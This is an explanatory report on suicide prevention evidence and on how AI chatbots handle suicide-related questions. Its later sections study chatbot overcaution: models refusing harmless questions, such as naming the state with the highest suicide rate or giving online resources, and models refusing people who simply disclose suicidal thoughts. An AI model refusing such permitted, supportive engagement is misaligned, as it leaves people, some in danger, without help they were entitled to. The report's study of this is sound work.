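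Asking also brings out things people would otherwise leave unsaid. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested software that estimated from people's written answers how much help they needed. The software tended to miss suicidal thoughts until the researchers added an explicit question about them. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because the software was judged against therapists who had just asked the same people about self-harm and suicide. Still, an assistant that waits for someone to raise the subject will probably miss people who would answer if asked.

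How a helper asks may also matter. According to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals clues for why some treatments are better than others*, a meta-analysis of 23 trials linked fewer suicide attempts to treatments that invited patients to tell the story of how they became suicidal. Those treatments differed from the others in many ways besides the opening interview, so the comparison is only suggestive. The finding fits the Lifeline's instruction to listen to the caller's account first and use questions to fill the gaps.

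### What callers report

The best-known study of crisis-line outcomes is *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2: Suicidal callers* (2007), also by Gould and colleagues. Counsellors at eight American centres asked 1,085 suicidal callers the same questions at the start and end of the call. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell significantly. The researchers reached 380 callers (35%) within about three weeks, and their hopelessness and pain had fallen further. About 12% of those reached said, without being asked, that the call had stopped them from harming or killing themselves.

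The study had no comparison group, which matters a lot because people tend to call when they feel worst. Suicidal feelings rise and fall over hours, so many callers would have felt somewhat better half an hour later even if nobody had answered. Callers also gave their answers to the person who had just helped them, and some may have wanted to be polite. The two thirds of callers the researchers did not reach again may have done worse than the others.

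In the study, the strongest predictor of whether callers were suicidal in the following weeks was how much they wanted to die at the end of the call. Relief during a call is therefore a useful sign, but the same result would appear if the calls had no effect and the least ill callers recovered fastest.

Written conversations seem to produce less relief, or at least people report less. Gould's group studied surveys that people filled in before and after using the Lifeline's online chat, which is the closest human equivalent to writing to an assistant. About two thirds of suicidal users said the chat had helped, but slightly fewer than half said they were less suicidal at the end. Many people left without completing the second survey, and they may have had different experiences.

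Researchers have run few randomised trials of crisis lines because they can't ethically leave some suicidal callers unanswered. Callers are often anonymous, may hang up at any moment and are too distressed to read a consent form. A trial large enough to measure deaths would have to follow thousands of callers for years. Ethics committees are also wary of suicide research. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of committee members feared that taking part in such research might increase a participant's risk.

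Researchers can randomise the training of counsellors. In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2013), Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 17 centres to receive a two-day course earlier or later. Monitors then listened to 1,507 calls from suicidal people without knowing which counsellors had taken the course. By the end of the call, callers who spoke to trained counsellors seemed less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed, and more hopeful, than those who spoke to untrained ones. The course did not make risk assessments more thorough. Callers tended to do better when counsellors explored their reasons for living and the people around them who could help.

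That trial is good evidence that the quality of the conversation affects how people feel when it ends. It compared callers who got a counsellor trained in the course with callers who got one who was not, and did not compare a call with no call. Shastri (2026) reports a broader claim in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*. The federal agency that funds 988 said in 2026 that studies show talking to a trained counsellor makes most people significantly more likely to feel better on the same four measures.

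Mishara's group likewise found that callers in the calls they monitored ended in a better state when helpers showed empathy and respect and worked through problems with them. Active listening in the narrow sense, mostly reflecting back what the caller has said, had no significant link with the outcome. Helpers may find it easier to show empathy to callers who are already improving, so it is uncertain whether the empathy caused the improvement. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of designing an assistant that only validates feelings.

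### Deaths after 988 opened

The first large study of deaths appeared in *JAMA* in April 2026. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that Vishal Patel and colleagues used death records from 1999 onwards to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued. They projected 39,901 deaths and counted 35,529, which is 11.0% fewer (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

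Patel and colleagues then looked for signs that the line was responsible. Suicides among young people fell by 18.2% in the ten states where answered calls grew most, and by 10.6% in the ten where they grew least. Among people over 65, who use the line less, the fall was 4.5%. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line should not affect, did not change significantly, and England had no similar fall in suicides among young people. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the baseline.

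These checks make it less likely that the fall was due to chance, but they do not show that the calls caused most of it. Monthly calls rose by 146% in the high-growth states and by 24% in the low-growth ones, yet the fall in the low-growth states was almost as large as the national average. Extending a straight line through the two groups gives a fall of about 9% for a state with no growth in calls. On that rough calculation, growth in calls would explain only about 2 of the 11 percentage points. The crisis line may have helped in other ways, for example through texts, publicity or better-funded centres, but other things that improved at the same time may also have contributed.

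In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher not involved in the study, raised the related objection that states where more people called may also have been spending more on suicide prevention in general.

The line's reach also limits how many deaths it could have prevented. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, estimated that 2.4% of the population had used it by the end of 2024. If 988 lowered deaths by talking to people, then at least 11% of the young people who would otherwise have died must have contacted it, even if it saved every one of them. If it saved one in three of those who contacted it, a third of that group must have done so. That is possible, since suicidal people are much more likely to call than others, but it is a large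 effect to attribute to the line alone.

### Safety plans and distance from danger

Safety plans have been linked to less suicidal behaviour, although the evidence comes mostly from hospitals. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared patients at nine emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. At five, suicidal patients made a safety plan before leaving, and staff phoned them at least twice afterwards. At the other four, they received the usual care. Over six months, 36 of 1,186 patients with plans (3.0%) had suicidal behaviour, which included preparations and interrupted attempts, compared with 24 of 454 without plans (5.3%). That is one fewer patient with suicidal behaviour for about every 44 who received the plan and the calls. Patients with plans were also about twice as likely to attend mental health treatment.

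This was a cohort comparison in which the plan was not assigned at random, so the five hospitals may have differed from the other four in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The study also cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls.

Chani Nuij and colleagues (2021) pooled six studies of safety plans and similar interventions, with 3,536 participants. The risk of suicidal behaviour was 43% lower among those who made a plan (confidence interval 20% to 59% lower), but the interventions had no significant effect on suicidal ideation. These results make sense if a plan gets people through a crisis without making them any happier. Most studies of crisis lines measure little besides how people feel, so they could miss a real benefit.

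The evidence for young people is weaker. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found limited evidence that safety planning works in this group, and the studies they reviewed had a moderate to high risk of bias. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* found that none of the suicide interventions tested in recent large trials with young people had changed suicidal thoughts or attempts overall, though a mobile app seemed to help those who had recently made an attempt. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes the evidence on treatments for young people as uncertain but still advises clinicians to make safety plans and counsel families about access to lethal means. This advice is reasonable when these steps take little time or effort and the alternative is to send a child home without any help.

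The last part of a safety plan overlaps with lethal-means counselling, for which the evidence is incomplete. Carol Runyan and colleagues (2016) followed parents who received this counselling when their child came to an American emergency department in a suicidal crisis. Fewer than 10% had kept all the medicines in the home locked up before the visit, and 76% said they did so afterwards. Among families with firearms, the share who said they kept them all locked up rose from 67% to 100%. The study had no comparison group, and parents may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

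Michael Anestis and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with 232 firearm owners in the Mississippi National Guard. Those who received lethal-means counselling adopted several safer storage practices and were still following them months later. The trial measured storage rather than suicide attempts, so its evidence belongs on the third rung, uptake of help.

The inference that safer storage reduces deaths rests on research into means restriction, which gives good reason to expect a benefit. But counselling works only in homes where someone acts on it, whereas a law changes access for millions of people whether they agree or not. An assistant can give much of the same advice at almost no cost, including to a parent who has never thought of asking a clinician, without discussing how an item could cause harm.

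### Keeping in touch

One of the few randomised trials in this field to find fewer suicides tested sending letters to former patients. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom (2001) identified 843 people in San Francisco who had left hospital after treatment for depression or a suicidal crisis and had refused further care or dropped out of it. They randomly assigned 389 to receive short letters for five years, monthly at first and later every three months. The letters expressed concern and asked for nothing. The other 454 received no letters.

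In the first two years, 7 people in the letter group died by suicide (1.8%) and 16 in the other group (3.5%). The difference was barely statistically significant, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the conclusion. It also narrowed in later years.

The World Health Organization later tested a more intensive version in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues (2008) assigned 1,867 people treated after a suicide attempt to usual care, either alone or with an hour-long information session and nine phone calls or visits over 18 months. Among those who received the contacts, 0.2% died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who did not. Usual care in these countries often meant no follow-up at all, which may help explain why such a modest programme had a surprisingly large effect.

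Results from richer countries have been less consistent. Allison Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of letters, postcards, phone calls and crisis cards. These contacts did not significantly reduce the share of people who harmed themselves again, although people who received them harmed themselves about a third fewer times on average. The estimated odds of suicide were 42% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 76% lower to 38% higher, so the reduction was not significant. In 2019 Katherine Comtois and colleagues reported a trial of caring text messages among 658 suicidal American soldiers and Marines. The messages had no significant effect on the two main outcomes, current suicidal thoughts and emergencies related to suicide risk. But 9% of those who received them attempted suicide over the year, compared with 15% of the others.

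Together, these trials suggest that brief contact helps some people, with little sign of harm. Motto's letters came from the staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital, and Comtois's participants had met the person who wrote to them, so these trials cannot show whether an automatic message would mean as much.

### When a crisis line sends the police

The harshest criticism of crisis lines concerns what happens when a counsellor and a caller cannot agree on how to keep the caller safe. If the caller is at imminent risk or an attempt is under way, the Lifeline's policy then requires the counsellor to request emergency services, even without the caller's consent. In many places, the police are among those who respond.

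*The Problem with 988*, a 2024 report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, argues that sending police or other emergency responders without a caller's consent does serious harm. Trans Lifeline, a peer-run service for transgender people that calls the police only with a caller's consent, helped to fund the report. It draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. It describes forced hospitalisation, police violence and lasting psychological harm, and says that Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people face the greatest danger. It also objects that 988 advertises itself as confidential without telling people that it may send someone to their door.

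The report is an advocacy document, and people who had bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. It shows that these harms happen and what they are like, but can't show how often they follow a call. Its complaint about secrecy had some basis. Leigh and colleagues formally requested data from the federal government in 2022 and 2023, and they say 988 officials largely refused to disclose how often interventions happened and how they ended. The public heard only that fewer than 2% of calls involved emergency services.

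According to Drapeau's white paper, the centres that reported data answered 1,968,317 calls between late 2019 and 2023 and sent emergency services on 38,759 of them, or 2.0%. Counsellors recorded 16,402 of these dispatches as involuntary, which is 0.8% of all calls. In another 5,578 cases, responders could not find the person, and the records don't include whether the person had agreed to the dispatch. If none of them had, involuntary dispatches would make up 1.1% of calls.

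The proportions are very different for calls that counsellors rated as imminent risk, where involuntary dispatches equalled about a quarter of the calls and voluntary dispatches another quarter. These figures are approximate because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately. The number of centres reporting also fell from 92 to 20 over the period, and those that continued may not have been typical.

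So the reassuring figure and the alarming one are both accurate. There is almost no chance that police will be sent to a caller who is lonely or worried about a friend, but a substantial chance that they will be sent to one who says he intends to die tonight and refuses every alternative. The chance may also depend on who answers the call. In an older sample of four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% at one to 8.5% at another.

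Fear of police involvement is much more common than police involvement itself. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital and 23% that they might end up in jail. The poll does not show how many people decide not to call, or call and hide how bad things are. But people with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that some people avoid helplines because of these concerns.

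In its reply on police intervention, 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges the impact of involuntary hospitalisation and the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response", but maintains that there are still good reasons to act when someone is about to die and can't or won't consent. Under its policy, involuntary dispatch is a last resort, centres should first look for alternatives such as mobile crisis teams of mental health workers, and a supervisor must review every dispatch afterwards. In a 2012 study that Drapeau describes, counsellors judged that in about 39% of 491 imminent-risk calls they had reduced the danger enough to make a rescue unnecessary.

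Neither side can show that its policy saves more lives. Nobody has published outcomes for the people whom emergency services reached without their consent, and people who were too frightened to call leave no record. The case for intervening is strongest when someone has already acted and may soon be unable to speak, because further conversation can then do little. It is weaker when the danger is what the person might do later, because counsellors cannot predict suicide well and a frightened caller can hang up.

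This dispute affects who talks to an assistant. In a survey of American adults under 50 that Ueda-Ballmer published in March 2026, far more named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. OpenAI's decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police may let some of them speak more freely than they would to a counsellor. It also means that if one of them has already taken steps to die, help will come only if they or someone nearby calls for it.

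## Judging who is asking and why

Most people who contact a crisis line are worried about themselves or someone close to them, so a counsellor can start from that assumption. An assistant can't, because people with different needs may ask it the same question. "How much of this medicine is dangerous?" may come from a man considering an overdose, a mother whose toddler has opened the bottle, a nurse checking a chart, a novelist working on a chapter or a student revising for an exam.

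### What an assistant can see

Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish several levels at which an assistant could look for signs of danger: the single message, the conversation so far, earlier sessions and the account as a whole. In a single message, a person may state suicidal intent plainly or only hint at it, for example by mentioning being a burden or feeling cut off from other people. Earlier messages are often more informative than the question itself. If a man spends twenty minutes describing his eviction and then asks about medicine, his interest is probably not academic.

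Past suicide attempts and self-injury are the most reliable signs of future risk, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, and most AI systems have no access to that history. In a text conversation, the assistant also can't hear that someone is crying or see who else is at home and what is within reach. It can't verify that a user is a nurse or a novelist, and even a true claim wouldn't rule out risk, because people in either job can be suicidal.

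An assistant sometimes has information about a user's suicidal thoughts that no one else has. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) estimate in *Suicide risk assessment* that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others about them. Some of them tell a chatbot, as in a case that Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*.

Models can recognise a crisis when the person states it openly. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues had a model sort 2,046 messages into six kinds of mental health crisis, or none, and tested how five models replied. Several replied fairly reliably to explicit disclosures, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. The researchers do not claim that their categories predict what a person will do next, which is a much harder problem.

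### Why prediction is weak

Clinicians who can meet a patient and read the medical record also struggle to tell who will die by suicide. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research on predicting suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to a summary by Teismann and colleagues, no single risk factor predicted suicide attempts or deaths much better than chance, and predictions had not improved in that time.

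Testing one factor at a time is a little unfair, since no sensible clinician relies on just one, but combining factors doesn't solve the problem. Teismann and colleagues describe a 2016 meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of 37 studies of psychiatric patients. Each study used at least two factors to identify a high-risk group. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The rate was six times higher in the high-risk group, but about 95% of that group did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did had not been classed as high-risk.

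Clinical judgement did no better in a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues. Clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who harmed themselves after leaving hospital as not at risk, and about 80% of those they rated high-risk did not harm themselves. Some of the high-risk patients may have avoided self-harm because staff watched and treated them, but that can't explain why clinicians missed so many of the patients who did harm themselves.

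Machine learning has not made suicide much easier to predict. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* cites a review which found that, for most statistical models, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

An assistant would also need to judge a person's risk tonight, not over the next five years, and prediction is harder over shorter periods because fewer people die in them. Teismann and colleagues used the accuracy that Large and colleagues found to estimate false alarms among patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. They calculated about 77 for every correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. The calculation assumes that the method is equally accurate over any period, which nobody has shown, but almost any method would produce many false alarms when deaths are so rare.

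*Self-harm* (NG225), a 2022 guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises clinicians not to use risk scales, or labels such as "low" and "high" risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also advises against using them to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. Clinicians should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

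A service with too few staff has to choose whom to see first, and for that a weak score may be better than none. An assistant has much less need to ration its help, because supporting one more person takes almost no extra resources.

An assistant should still consider what people tell it, even though predictions of suicide are weak. Teismann and colleagues describe a precautionary approach, in which a serious and plausible threat justifies action even if nobody can quantify it. They compare this to a doctor investigating chest pain without first predicting a heart attack. Similarly, if a man writes that he wants to die tonight, the assistant can respond to that statement without predicting whether he will.

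### What base rates do to an alarm

Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that 14.3 million people in the United States had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, 4.6 million made a plan and 2.2 million attempted suicide. In 2023, 49,246 people died by suicide. That is about one death for every 290 people with serious thoughts and one for every 45 who made an attempt. These ratios are rough because the figures come from different years and the survey relies on what people are willing to report.

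Detecting signs of planning in a conversation is easier than predicting a death, but the same arithmetic applies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, as ABC7 News reported in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users. It now has more than a billion. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share, but if the share has not changed, at least 1.5 million people now have such conversations each week.

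Among a million users, 1,500 show signs of planning. A detector with 95% sensitivity would catch 95% of them, or 1,425 users, and miss 75. If it had 99% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12.5% of its 11,410 alarms would be correct.

The general formula, with p as the share of people who really are at risk, is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

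A much larger share of people who ask method questions is likely to be in danger. Nobody has published the real share, but suppose it is 20%. Then 2,000 of 10,000 askers are in danger. The same detector catches 1,900 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the others, so 96% of its alarms are correct.

That result is too good to rely on, because the detector would probably do worse with this group. A novelist's question about a method shares many words with a suicidal person's, so the two are harder to tell apart than either is from a request for a recipe. The last row of the table shows a detector with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

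| People checked | Share at risk | Sensitivity / specificity | Alarms that are right | Share at risk among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.15% | 95% / 99% | 12.5% | 0.008% |
| People asking method questions | 20% | 95% / 99% | 96% | 1.2% |
| The same people, weaker detector | 20% | 70% / 80% | 47% | 8.6% |

The last column matters most when deciding whether to give method detail. If the assistant gave full answers to everyone the weaker detector did not flag, about one in twelve of those people would be at risk.

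The 12.5% figure may be too pessimistic for explicit statements. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of all users could not have produced OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% unless OpenAI had corrected for the false flags, so its method is probably more specific. With 99.9% specificity, about 59% of flags would be correct. But people who only hint at their plans would still be hard to find, and OpenAI's estimate does not include them.

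The harm from false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm only adds a sentence offering help, seven false alarms for every correct one are easy to tolerate. If it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, a billion weekly users would produce more than 11 million cases a week. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that already can't keep up. The same error rate would be indefensible if an alarm sent police to someone's home.

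### A rule for withholding detail

A developer can decide whether an assistant should give a particular detail without identifying which of the people asking are at risk. Suppose N people ask the same question in much the same words. The assistant can't tell them apart, so it has to treat them alike. Let p be the share who are at risk, h the average added harm to each of them if they get the detail, and c the average loss to each of the others if they don't get it.

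Giving the detail causes N × p × h of harm. Withholding it causes N × (1 − p) × c of loss. N appears on both sides and cancels out, so the assistant should withhold the detail when:

p × h > (1 − p) × c

Rearranged, this means withholding the detail when p is greater than c ÷ (h + c). The more serious the harm is compared with the loss, the smaller the share of people at risk has to be. The ratios here are invented, but they show how far the threshold moves:

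| Kind of detail | h compared with c | Withhold if the share at risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy in a novel | 1,000 times as large | 0.1% |
| A specific fact for a student's essay | 100 times as large | 1% |
| A fact as important to other askers as to those at risk | Equal | 50% |
| Urgent first aid after an accident | One tenth as large | 91% |

For most method detail, the harm of giving it to someone at risk (h) includes some chance of death, while the harm of withholding it from someone who is not at risk (c) is a less precise paragraph or a few minutes spent looking elsewhere. Very likely, more than 1% of people who ask method questions are at risk, so the rule favours withholding the detail from nearly everyone.

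In the earlier calculation, giving all 10,000 imaginary people a full answer led to two additional deaths. If 2,000 of them were at risk, withholding the detail would be wrong only if the other 8,000 together lost more than those two lives were worth. Each of the 8,000 would have to mind going without the detail as much as a one in 4,000 chance of dying. If the full answer caused only 0.2 additional deaths, the figure would be one in 40,000, and it's hard to think of a plot point worth even that risk.

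If people can easily find the facts elsewhere, both h and c are smaller, so the decision changes only if h shrinks much more than c.

Deciding whether to offer support needs a separate calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the person asking is at risk, *b* the benefit of the offer to someone at risk, and *a* the annoyance to someone who is not. The assistant should offer support when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*. A novelist loses only a few seconds reading a kind sentence about where to get help, so *a* is tiny and the offer is worthwhile even when *p* is small.

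Under both calculations, the assistant should therefore withhold the detail and offer support, whoever is asking. It can still adjust how much support it offers. One sentence may be enough for a student writing an essay, while someone who has talked about feeling hopeless needs more. Asking directly about suicide can resolve some of the doubt, but the assistant should still withhold the detail if the person says no, since many people hide suicidal thoughts.

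This rule is consistent with NICE's advice because nobody loses support because of a score. It also relies less on prediction, since it requires only the share of askers who are at risk. Teismann and colleagues accept that statistics may be useful for groups even though they fail for individuals.

### Where the rule fails

The rule works badly when the other askers urgently need the information. If the mother's toddler has swallowed some of the medicine, withholding the detail could lead to the child's death, and a lecture about self-harm would waste time. Applied strictly, the rule might then favour giving the detail to everyone, including the man who is thinking of taking the medicine himself.

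The assistant can instead tell the mother to call a poison centre or emergency services immediately, whatever the amount, with the packaging in hand. That is also the right reply to someone who has taken something on purpose and is now frightened. It gives neither of them a figure to compare with what is in the bottle. A developer who applies the rule mechanically would compare only giving a detail with withholding it, and could miss this better reply.

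Clinical requests are harder to handle because a nurse may need an exact figure, and a vague answer could harm a patient. But professionals have other sources. For example, NICE directs staff treating self-poisoning to Britain's national poisons service and standard clinical references. A nurse who can use those loses little if a general-purpose assistant withholds the figure.

In a hospital's own product, where the employer has checked who can log in, the share of askers at risk is probably lower and an unhelpful answer does more harm, so fuller answers may be justified. A profession claimed in a public chatbot is less reliable evidence than a login. If claiming one changed the answer, people in danger would have a reason to do so, and the share at risk would rise among those who did.

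Safety questions from families fall in between. When a parent asks what to lock away, c is high for the list of things to secure and close to zero for how anyone would use them for self-harm. The rule therefore works much better if the developer applies it to each piece of information rather than to the whole question.

Nobody has measured p or h for any of these questions, so the rule shows what a developer has to believe to justify a policy, not whether that belief is true. The rule also treats h as a net figure, so if withholding a detail drove some people to a more dangerous source, that harm would count against withholding it. Because the rule only adds up gains and losses, a developer can't use it to answer the objection from autonomy.

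### Minors and age estimation

Age is one of the few facts about a user that developers now try to estimate systematically. High-school students in the United States report suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts at higher rates than adults do, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, so a 15-year-old who asks about self-harm is probably more likely than an adult to be suicidal. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites two laws, Britain's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243, among the reasons chatbot companies need effective age checks.

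OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The system uses the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account (*Age prediction in ChatGPT*). Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 move to ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards on self-harm and other subjects. An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI promised to choose the under-18 version when in doubt.

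ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that it had classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. If that error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode.

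When adults far outnumber minors, a policy of playing safe affects many people who don't need it, even if the system wrongly flags only a small share of adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million under-age users and 900 million adults, and the system catches 88% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults (an invented figure). It would then place 88 million minors and 45 million adults in teen mode, so about a third of the people there would be adults.

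Outside tests suggest that the system can also miss a plain statement of age. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI said that people who state that they are between 13 and 17 go into the teen version automatically. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes tests on accounts registered to adults. The testers said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing.

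These errors would be much more dangerous if an adult account gave access to method detail. When the assistant withholds it from everyone, a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult is no more likely to get it, but may lose the extra protection on role-play, the encouragement to involve a trusted adult and any alert to a parent.

Alerts to parents need particular care because a false alarm reveals something private, and even a correct alert may reach a parent who is part of the problem. The Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The testers inferred that the system relies more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who first mentions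 suicide when they are most in danger.

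## Refusal and what it does to the person asking

An assistant that withholds method detail from nearly everyone who asks will turn down many people, some of whom will be in danger. Its developer has to decide whether the assistant should refuse only the detail and keep talking with the person, or end the conversation as well.

An assistant can refuse even someone who hasn't asked for anything dangerous. If a man writes only that he wants to die, there is no method detail to withhold, so refusing to discuss the subject just denies him a conversation.

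### How training can merge the two refusals

Developers train models partly by grading sample replies and rewarding those that meet a written standard. If the standard requires refusing all requests about self-harm, a model can learn to refuse any message that mentions suicide, including pleas for help, which contain many of the same words as questions about methods.

Two early OpenAI documents show how little some standards required of a refusal. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes instructions for a program that sorted refusals by style. In one style, meant for self-harm, the reply had to acknowledge the person's feelings and encourage them to seek help, but it could not name a specific service or phone number. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) includes a standard for "soft refusals", with a question about methods as its example. It required an empathetic apology,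 listed a statement that the model couldn't comply as preferable, and marked asking for more information as undesirable. A model trained this way would have scored higher for expressing sympathy and probably lower for asking whether the person was safe, which is one of the first things a crisis counsellor does.

OpenAI now asks its models to offer support as well as refuse, but many models have shown the older habit of only refusing. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the American service Crisis Text Line, describes tests of "exaggerated safety" in which chatbots refused even to explain what suicide is.

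### Thirty questions, three chatbots

The best-known measurements of what chatbots refuse come from the 2025 RAND study by McBain and colleagues. They are now out of date, since 404 Media dates the tests to October 2024. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the study tested ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Thirteen clinicians (three psychiatrists and ten psychologists) rated 30 questions about suicide from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone would use a direct answer to end a life. The researchers asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies.

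The chatbots' responses matched the clinicians' risk ratings at the two ends of the scale. All three declined the very-high-risk questions every time, and ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk ones every time. Between those extremes, their responses followed the ratings less closely. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time and to low-risk questions 73% of the time. HealthDay (2025) reports that Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's, and Gemini declined even to name the state with the highest suicide rate.

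The gap between 78% and 73% matters less than it seems, because the list had only five questions at each of those levels and the difference comes to 25 replies out of 500. The low-risk figure was 73% because ChatGPT refused harmless requests, including one for good online resources. The 78% is more worrying than the gap, because some of those questions were about lethality.

These scores show whether a chatbot withheld the requested detail, but not how it treated the person asking. A bare refusal, a crisis number and a long, kind reply that left out the facts would all have counted as indirect. In one of the five high-risk questions, an imaginary person who felt out of options asked for the chatbot's opinion rather than for facts about methods. A good reply would have engaged with that despair. Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study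 finds*, adds that the refusals tended to be generic and that some included an outdated hotline number.

When RAND researchers repeated the questions with newer models in March 2026, most of the refusals to answer harmless questions had disappeared. Cantor and colleagues found that ChatGPT's app answered the request for online resources all 100 times, and that Gemini's app gave the national number of suicides all 100 times.

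Two of the questions asked for advice, one on behalf of the user and one for anyone having suicidal thoughts. The app for Grok, made by xAI, answered neither directly in 200 attempts. The other four apps answered them directly between 90% and 100% of the time, though a reply that mainly gave crisis numbers could count as a direct answer. When the researchers reached Grok through the interface that software developers use, it answered both questions every time. Something in the app, rather than the underlying model's training, probably produced the refusals.

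### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied how models respond when someone discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, whether or not they ask for anything. They tested eight models, from small open ones such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. The messages came from three collections of real posts: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a set of social-media posts about self-harm, and 243 from X.

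Goel and colleagues had each model answer each post under four conditions, in a 2×2 design. The prompt included labels describing the signs of risk in the post, a protocol for replying that the researchers had written with clinicians, both, or neither. This let them separate the effect of the labels from that of the protocol.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, then judged the replies with the source model and condition hidden. It recorded whether each reply refused to engage and checked for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring what the person had written, expressing stigma, giving wrong information, agreeing with harmful beliefs or sounding too certain. A reply with at least one fault counted as risky. Giving only a referral counted as refusal, although it is closer to redirection.

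With no labels or protocol, Phi-4-mini refused between 21% and 28% of posts, depending on the collection, and Llama refused between 10% and 19%. GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and the other five models rarely refused. Risky replies were much more common than refusals. On the Reddit posts, they ranged from 18% of replies for Gemini to 64% for MedGemma, a small medical model. Most of the danger in these replies therefore came from models that engaged, usually because they paid too little attention to what the person had disclosed.

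The two models that refused most often show how differently the labels and the protocol worked. These are their results on the Reddit posts:

| What the model received | Llama: refused | Llama: risky | Phi-4-mini: refused | Phi-4-mini: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 12.9% | 55.5% | 21.5% | 49.3% |
| Post and labels | 1.2% | 71.8% | 18.6% | 59.4% |
| Post and protocol | 1.4% | 2.6% | 10.7% | 5.2% |
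| Post, labels and protocol | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |

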